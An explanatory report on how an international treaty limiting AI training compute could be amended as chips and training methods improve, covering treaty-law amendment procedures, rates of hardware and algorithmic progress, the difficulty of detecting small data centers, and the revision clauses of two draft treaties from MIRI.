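# Amending an international treaty on AI compute by consensus as hardware changes

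## What a compute treaty would limit and how treaties are changed

Under a compute treaty, states would limit the computing power that anyone under their authority may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several groups have published drafts, but no such treaty exists. Its central provision would be a numerical limit, which would become outdated as chips get faster and developers learn to get the same results from fewer calculations. The parties would need a way to revise it, and international law lets them design almost any procedure they like. If they design none, the default rules allow each state to refuse to be bound by a change.

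### Why treaty drafters choose compute

"Compute" can mean the chips and data centers on which AI runs, or the amount of calculation used in a task such as training a model. A limit on training applies to the amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes the fullest legal case for regulating AI by the amount of compute used. It argues that training requires compute, and that compute is an objective quantity that a developer can estimate before training and an inspector can verify afterwards.

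The estimate can come from either of two simple calculations. For the most common type of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶, operations. The other calculation multiplies four hardware figures: the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. A developer has to settle all these figures when planning a large run, so a government can ask for them before the run begins.

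The chips also matter because only a handful of companies design and manufacture the specialized processors that large training runs need. A leading model costs millions of dollars to train, so, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, a high threshold does not affect small companies, universities or individual researchers. Chips have a further advantage for a treaty because they are physical goods that customs officers and inspectors can count, unlike software or ideas.

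Limiting what AI systems can do would be more direct than limiting compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it exists. Performance generally rises with training compute, but Pistillo and colleagues describe occasional surprising leaps, and they expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities not yet observed in existing ones. A rule about capabilities would apply only after someone had trained and tested the model, and by then the developer or a thief could already be using it.

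Compute is a rough proxy for danger. It does not track every risk, and a better training method can produce an equally capable model below the limit. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and should pair it with a mechanism for updating it. A treaty that banned training above a certain threshold would rely on the number much more than they recommend. It would also need the updating mechanism more, because a misplaced ban either stops harmless work or permits what the parties meant to prevent, while a misplaced filter creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses some models.

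### Units and limits

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and adjusts its parameters step by step. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP it takes, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the compute that a task uses to the distance a car has traveled, so chip speed corresponds to the car's speed.

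A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, such as a ban or a duty to report. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ operations. Drafters who adopt such a threshold must also decide what counts as a single training run, because developers often train a finished model further and could otherwise split one large run into several small ones.

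A cluster limit caps the total chip speed that an owner may connect in one facility or network, or may connect without outside monitoring. Since chips differ in speed, drafters need a common unit, and a convenient one is the H100-equivalent. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The definition has to specify the number format because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for AI.

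A limit on cluster size also restricts training runs, because a smaller cluster takes longer to perform the same number of operations. At full rated speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years for 10²⁶ operations. If the chips in a real training run reach 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents finish the run in about 290 days, and 1,000 need eight years. A cluster limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore make a run of that size impractical even if the treaty had no training threshold. Both limits would need revision, though for partly different reasons. Better training methods weaken either limit, while faster chips mainly make a forbidden cluster cheaper to build and easier to hide.

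### The default rules of treaty law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the general rules for making, interpreting and changing treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. Articles 39 to 41 cover changes, and most of their provisions apply only where a treaty has no procedure of its own.

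Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement among themselves. Article 40 adds rules for treaties with many members. A state that proposes an amendment for all the parties must notify them all, and each has the right to take part in deciding on the proposal and negotiating the amendment. The amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Unless it declares a different intention, a state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the old text governs its dealings with any member that has not accepted the amendment.

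A state that rejects an amendment can keep the others from lawfully raising a compute limit, but it cannot stop them from lowering the limit among themselves. Suppose that ten states have accepted a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and nine of them agree to lower it to 10²⁵. The nine now owe one another the lower limit, while the tenth may still train up to 10²⁶. Because this would leave them more restricted than a rival, some of the nine may refuse to accept the amendment unless the tenth does too. Now suppose instead that the nine want to raise the threshold to 10²⁷, perhaps because safety methods have improved. They still owe the tenth state the old limit, so any run above 10²⁶ would breach that obligation, even if the other eight states allow it.

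Article 41 covers agreements in which two or more parties modify a treaty only between themselves. They may do so if the treaty permits it. If the treaty does not address the matter, they may do so only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties and is compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole, and they must notify the others. Under this test, two states could normally agree to observe a stricter compute limit, but they could not agree to ignore the limit.

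### Ways of deciding and ways of being bound

Treaties can replace most of these defaults. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, divide the amendment process into three parts: adoption, when the parties settle the text; entry into force, when the change takes legal effect; and coverage, the set of states it binds. The terms diplomats use for changing treaties are easier to tell apart when matched to these parts.

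Consensus, unanimity and majority vote are decision rules used mostly at the adoption stage. Under consensus there is no vote. The chair presents a text, and it passes if no participating state formally objects. Unanimity requires every party to express its agreement, so a state can block a text just by abstaining or not attending. Because one state can stop a decision under either rule, Bélanger and Morin count them as the same. Under majority voting, the number of votes needed depends on the size of the majority required and on which states are counted. In a treaty with 100 parties, two-thirds of all parties is 67 states. If 60 attend the meeting and 10 of those abstain, two-thirds of the parties present and voting is 34.

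Even where a treaty allows a majority decision, delegates usually seek consensus, but they negotiate knowing roughly how a vote would go. A state that knows it would lose has a reason to settle for a concession. It would not have that reason if it could block the amendment alone.

An ordinary amendment changes the main text of the treaty. After adoption, it normally goes back to national capitals for ratification, which can take years and in the United States generally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Simplified revision is a quicker route for details that the drafters expected to change. They put numbers, lists or technical standards in an annex with its own amendment procedure, which often requires a lower majority or no new round of ratification. A compute limit could sit in such an annex if the parties were willing to let the most important number in the treaty be changed this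 way.

Under the usual rule, a state that does nothing has not accepted an amendment. Tacit acceptance reverses this, so the amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Depending on the treaty, "enough" may be a single state or a sizable minority. Where a treaty allows opting out, a state that objects in time keeps its old obligations, while the change binds the others. Many treaties combine tacit acceptance with opting out, so that an annex changes automatically for every state except the objectors. Under some treaties, a reluctant state must either accept the change or leave the treaty.

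States can also postpone the hard decisions by using a framework convention, in which they first agree on general aims and institutions and later add specific obligations in separate treaties, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas consider this model for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They warn that many framework conventions have had little effect, and they favor a hybrid with a wide scope and firm obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. One binding example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on compute.

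### What environmental treaties provide

The best statistics on these procedures come from environmental law, because its treaties often contain lists and limits that become outdated as science advances. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental agreements from 1857 to 2015, each with at least three member states. They found provisions on amendment in 335, just under half. Many of these treaties have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes, so the 335 agreements contain 491 procedures, of which 163 apply only to annexes.

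The rules for adoption, entry into force and coverage occur in 52 combinations. Bélanger and Morin group these into four types according to the control each leaves to a single state. Two procedures were too unclear to classify.

| Type | What one unwilling state can do | Procedures | Share | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Stop the change for everyone | 166 | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
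| Soft Veto | Block adoption; after adoption, stay outside | 100 | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Stay outside, but not stop the others | 193 | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the change or leave the treaty | 30 | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |

An agreement on oil spills in the Arctic has a typical Hard Veto. All the parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it takes effect 120 days after the last of them reports that it has finished its domestic procedures. The international treaty on plant genetic resources for food has a Soft Veto. Its members adopt amendments by consensus, and an amendment takes effect after two-thirds of them ratify it, but only for those that have ratified. This allows what political scientists call empty promises, in which a government joins the consensus to avoid blame and then never ratifies.

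The United Nations climate convention of 1992 belongs to the Soft Majority type. If attempts at consensus fail, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. It takes effect once three-quarters of all parties have accepted it, and binds only the parties that accepted it. Treaties of this type change most often, but their parties end up bound by different rules. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 substances and later added 20 more. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11. A chemical ban still keeps some of the chemical out of the environment when some states don't accept it, but a compute limit is less useful to the states that observe it if the states with the largest data centers are outside it.

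Hard majority procedures avoid the gaps by making members accept an amendment or leave the treaty. In the tropical timber agreement, producing and consuming countries form two blocs with 1,000 votes each, and a country's votes depend partly on its share of the market. An amendment needs two-thirds of the producers' votes and 60 percent of the consumers'. After enough members in both blocs have ratified it, the rest have 90 days to do the same or they cease to be parties. Very few procedures can bind a state that has neither accepted a change nor left, and these usually cover minor matters or protect the states with most at stake. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, an amendment can bind an ordinary member without its acceptance, but the original parties (the United States, the Soviet Union and the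 United Kingdom) each have a veto.

Having an amendment procedure clearly helps. Agreements with one averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for those without. These averages are weaker evidence about which procedure works best, because drafters who expect frequent changes probably choose looser rules, and counting amendments gives a small correction to an annex the same weight as a deep cut in a limit. More than half of the annex procedures are of the Soft Majority type, which may explain much of that type's lead in average amendments.

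The study is more informative about what powerful states accept. Bélanger and Morin measure inequality within a treaty as the richest party's share of the members' combined economic output, minus the share it would have if all were equal. If one of three parties has 60 percent of the output, the result is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. Treaties with more unequal membership were less likely to have an amendment procedure, and Hard Veto treaties had the most unequal membership of the four types. Treaties that included the United States or Russia were more likely to have Hard Veto rules. China appeared more often in treaties with Soft Majority rules, though Bélanger and Morin attribute this partly to its tendency to join large global agreements and stay out of small ones. New treaties increasingly included amendment rules, but the mix of types stayed about the same, so procedures did not become more permissive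 over time.

A compute treaty would probably resemble the agreements at the restrictive end of this range. AI chips and the companies that train the largest models are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other states set its limit. Environmental treaties are an imperfect guide, and a veto is more likely in a compute treaty, because a state that falls behind on a pollutant does not usually fear for its security.

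### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty limits compute, and governments are not negotiating one. The most important talks are between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The stated purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote at the time that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

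Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so later negotiators have no text to amend. The two countries still compete over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

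At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Arab News reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The next day he told the Security Council that this would involve common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A training threshold could be one such baseline, though Guterres did not propose a number or a procedure for revising it. He leaves office at the end of December. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen the week before the Barbados summit, had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

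## How chip and software progress make a compute limit out of date

A compute limit goes out of date as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Cheaper chips let more companies and states reach the limit, and the parties to a treaty can respond with more inspections and better tracking. Better training methods let developers build systems with dangerous capabilities using less compute than the limit, so the parties have to lower it, and any state with a veto can block that change.

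### Cheaper and faster chips

Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks hardware progress by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. According to its *Chip performance per dollar*, this measure has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023 after inflation, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much performance every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

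Suppose a treaty sets its training threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed would reach it in about 117 days, or in 290 days using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of rated speed. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 per chip, the chips alone cost $260 million. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the same performance will cost about $35 million after five years. If performance per dollar doubles only every 2.5 years, it will cost $65 million.

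Leading developers reach a compute limit much sooner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that they have increased the compute in their largest language-model training runs about fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, judges that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. The largest known AI data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole center were used for one run, again with 8-bit numbers and at half its maximum speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in 19 hours.

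Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which complicates these measurements. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. The 49 percent figure excludes this gain because it is based on Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. Halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves TPP unchanged. If a treaty measured clusters in TPP, the owner of a permitted cluster could therefore double its operations per second by switching to numbers half as long.

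A training threshold in FLOP avoids this problem if it counts each operation on shorter numbers in full. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Developers would count either the operations they actually perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Using shorter numbers would then let a developer finish a permitted run sooner, but not make the run larger.

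### Fewer operations for the same result

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparisons between OpenAI's models on this test suggest that the compute needed for a given score falls two- to fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for part of it.

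Estimates of the speed of software progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, meaning a developer needs between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from a large dataset, and leaves out the later training that produces today's reasoning models.

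One newer estimate starts from a simple equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old capability with compute smaller by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. This gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family alone gives 4 times a year and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

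The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, it measures how fast the compute requirement fell, using the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the requirement fell by a median factor of 16 a year over all levels, and by a factor of 60 in an average with subjective weights. Each level has few models, so a single efficient one can change the estimated rate a great deal. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

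Some of this progress might slow under a treaty. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If states banned large training runs, developers would have no new large models to imitate, but they would still have the old ones. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and anyone can download many of them.

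The rate of software progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. These measurements, together with published estimates for improvements they did not test, explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI reads the results as showing an advantage of about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

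If this pattern holds generally, a low limit goes out of date more slowly than the headline rates suggest, because developers below it cannot use the improvements that work best at large scale. The evidence is still thin, since the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any proposed limit, and did not test better data or later training. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. A negotiator could defend a planning figure anywhere from 2 to 20 times a year.

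### How fast the limit loses its meaning

Let g be the yearly gain, the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep as many as 16 H100s without monitoring, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, the 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft would require approval and monitoring. They need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban would begin, which is longer than most people would wait for an illegal run.

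After three years with g = 3, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴/27, or about 3.7 × 10²², and the same 16 chips can do the training in 27 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column gives the time until the capability needs only 10²² FLOP, which a developer could use without asking for permission.

| Yearly gain g | Compute needed after three years (10²⁴ FLOP at the start) | Time on 16 H100s | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
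|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 91 days | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 18 hours | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 hours | 1.5 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | 1.1 |

The bottom rows are implausible forecasts, since nobody has shown that such rates can last for three years or that they hold at any scale. But even at g = 3, a dispute that blocks revision for three years has the same effect as raising the limit 27-fold. If the old limit stays in force whenever the parties fail to agree, a state that wants looser rules can get them by waiting.

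Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. After three years of 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, the permitted cluster costs about $150,000 instead of $500,000. Its owner still needs 27 days for the run, because the cap fixes the cluster's speed. Someone who ignores the cap and spends $500,000 gets the computing power of 53 H100s and finishes in about eight days.

The parties could write the formula into the treaty and let the limit fall automatically, but they would have to choose the rate of progress, g, in advance. If they chose 3 and the true rate was 10, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate was 2, it would be more than three times too low and would forbid harmless work. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at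 the usual rate. A similar discovery between two review conferences could use up the whole safety margin.

For this reason, some treaty proposals also restrict research to lower g. If a ban on research into more efficient training cut g from 3 to 1.3, the capability in the example would still need 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, and the requirement would take more than 17 years to fall to 10²² FLOP. The parties would then have time for slow negotiations. To enforce the restrictions, Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and a list of approved methods for monitored runs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

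Nobody knows how far such a ban would lower g. Unlike chips, which states can switch off, a method cannot be withdrawn once people have learned it. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that rules aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Training across small clusters and computing after training

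A cluster limit relies on the assumption that a large run needs many chips in one place. During training, chips constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. As networks get faster and developers find ways to exchange less data, they can spread a run over several sites. A hundred permitted clusters of 16 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days if they lost no time to communication. They would lose some in practice, but leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for reducing the loss.

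The drafters of a cluster limit have to decide what counts as one cluster, which adds more numbers that need updating. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on the same task, or if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second. They also cap a cluster's total memory, because a cluster with little memory is harder to use for training a large model. Barnett suggests lowering the cluster limit if this fails, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Either step would intrude on more ordinary computer owners, and a skilled developer might still disguise the traffic.

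Speed in FLOP per second is also an incomplete measure of a cluster's usefulness. Memory and the links between chips matter a great deal for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Two clusters with the same H100-equivalent rating can therefore differ widely in the work they do.

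A training threshold also leaves out inference, the computing a finished model does when someone uses it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. On some tests, they brought as large an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A developer could stay below the training threshold and make up some of the difference by using more computing on each answer. This is also getting cheaper, as *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

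Inference is harder to restrict than training. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, a user would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If a few chips are enough, the parties would have to monitor even small clusters, and a lower training threshold would not help with models that already exist.

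### Why a lower limit is harder to enforce

If better methods make a limit too high, the treaty's parties can lower it, but inspectors then have to find the smaller sites it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, bringing all new chips into such sites, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the level of compute below which the available measures stop working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as the limit falls.

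Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. Data centers that large have cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small site. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The next table lists these observations with the largest run that each site could complete in 117 days, using 8-bit numbers and running the chips at half their rated speed.

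| Site in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Largest run in 117 days | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 10²⁷ FLOP | Very large power and cooling equipment; difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the size of building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10²⁵ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
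| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-meter container |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which covers the whole table. Each tenfold cut in a limit moves inspectors down one row. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit tenfold about every two years if g = 3, and every year if g = 10. A violator who is willing to wait makes inspection harder, because a site half the size can finish the same run in twice the time.

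Electricity records have the same weakness. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that level inspectors would also have to rule out millions of ordinary commercial customers. Hardware progress makes detection harder even if the limit stays the same. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so a 10-megawatt site could hold 2.7 times as much computing power after three years.

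All this assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if owners actively conceal them. Public records let analysts trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in existence to the companies that own them, and much of the rest is probably traceable too. That leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling is one reason to take this number seriously. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025.

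The other two tasks stay manageable for longer. Inspectors at a monitored site can watch each chip, whatever the limit is. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and three companies make their high-speed memory. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began, and an earlier treaty would leave fewer chips to look for.

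The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single public analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult. A state that cannot check whether its rival observes a lower limit could therefore have an honest reason to block it, and may prefer an outdated limit that both sides can verify.

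### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics argue that no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a fixed amount of risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds problems with three assumptions behind the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP: that authorities can measure training compute or obtain reliable figures for it, that the number separates risky models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

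Recent models support the critics on the second assumption. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Ranking the two by compute would have put the weaker model first. A threshold also does not stop people from using a capable model once its developer has released it. Models that anyone can download are only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

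Supporters of a compute limit reply that the alternatives are worse. Even Ansari accepts that compute is easier to detect, restrict and count than data, algorithms or finished models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but because nobody can predict capabilities before training, they use compute as "an available proxy" and set the limit low to allow for the uncertainty. They would also monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to see how capable such models are becoming and adjust the limits.

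The reply is convincing about why the treaty should limit compute, but less convincing about any particular limit. A low limit leaves a margin for improvements in training methods, but its drawbacks begin immediately. The proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would already have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which few people regard as catastrophic. The margin also shrinks every year, so the defense works only if the parties can keep revising the limit.

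Governments may disagree about whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. A government that uses the threshold to pick out the few most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, and some researchers have recommended that the European Union raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower the threshold as better methods reduce the compute that capability requires. Under a consensus rule, two such governments could agree on a number when they sign a treaty, find it outdated a few years later, and veto each other's corrections.

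## Draft AI treaties and their revision clauses

Two of the most detailed draft treaties on compute share much of their text but differ on who may change the limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It lets a majority of a 15-member council change a training threshold. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published their version in November 2025. Their council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can block a change.

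Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The drafters on the website call their numbers guesses and say they are not well versed in international law, so some gaps in the text are probably oversights. A state that opposed a change could still exploit those gaps.

### Majority rule or a veto for two

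The website draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties meet in a conference at least once a year. An Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten for states that the conference elects for two years. A technical secretariat under a director-general does the daily work and proposes changes to technical definitions. Council members try to reach consensus on each proposal. If they have not done so within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. The permanent members have no veto and ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough to change the limit on AI training for every party.

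Amending the main text is much harder. At least a third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and every party must accept it. If the Council recommends the proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, similar to a rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any government can still block an amendment by rejecting it, but not by failing to respond because it is too busy or divided.

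Scher and colleagues give the Council more power relative to the other parties. The Council must send all parties any proposed amendment and the reasons for it, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them.

| | Website draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, no vetoes | United States and China at first, each with a veto |
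| Changing a limit | Majority of members voting | Either member can block it |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members voting | Approval by both members |
| Amending the main text | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it | Consensus of the Council alone |
| Exception for a training run above the ban | Two-thirds of the Council | Decision of the technical body, which either member can veto |
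| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

A party outside this smaller Council must accept an amendment or leave the treaty. Leaving requires 12 months' notice, during which the state has to hand over or disable every chip cluster above the limit. Even after it leaves, other states may sabotage or bomb its data centers as a last resort if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by arguing that no AI agreement can work without these two countries and that the treaty can adapt faster when fewer states have to agree.

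Amending the treaty by consensus may be slower than its drafters hope. The draft does not mention whether a Council member needs its legislature's approval, such as a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, before joining a consensus on an amendment.

Under the website draft, the ten elected members could vote together to set a limit that all five permanent members opposed. The United States and China would probably not sign a treaty that allowed this, and if they did, they could threaten to withdraw whenever they lost an important vote.

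### The numbers that would need revising

Both drafts use the same training thresholds. Scher and colleagues put them in a list of definitions, while the website draft puts them in the article on training. The director-general can change some of the numbers in an emergency under both drafts.

| Number | What it controls | Covered by the emergency power? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on larger training runs | Yes |
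| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that train an existing model further | Yes |
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need a report in advance and are subject to monitoring | Yes |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities | Yes |
| 25 gigabits per second | Machines with faster connections count as one cluster | Unclear |
| 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Clusters with more must be in monitored facilities (Scher and colleagues only) | Unclear |

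The limit of 10²³ FLOP also applies to all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Without this rule, a developer could keep improving a model trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

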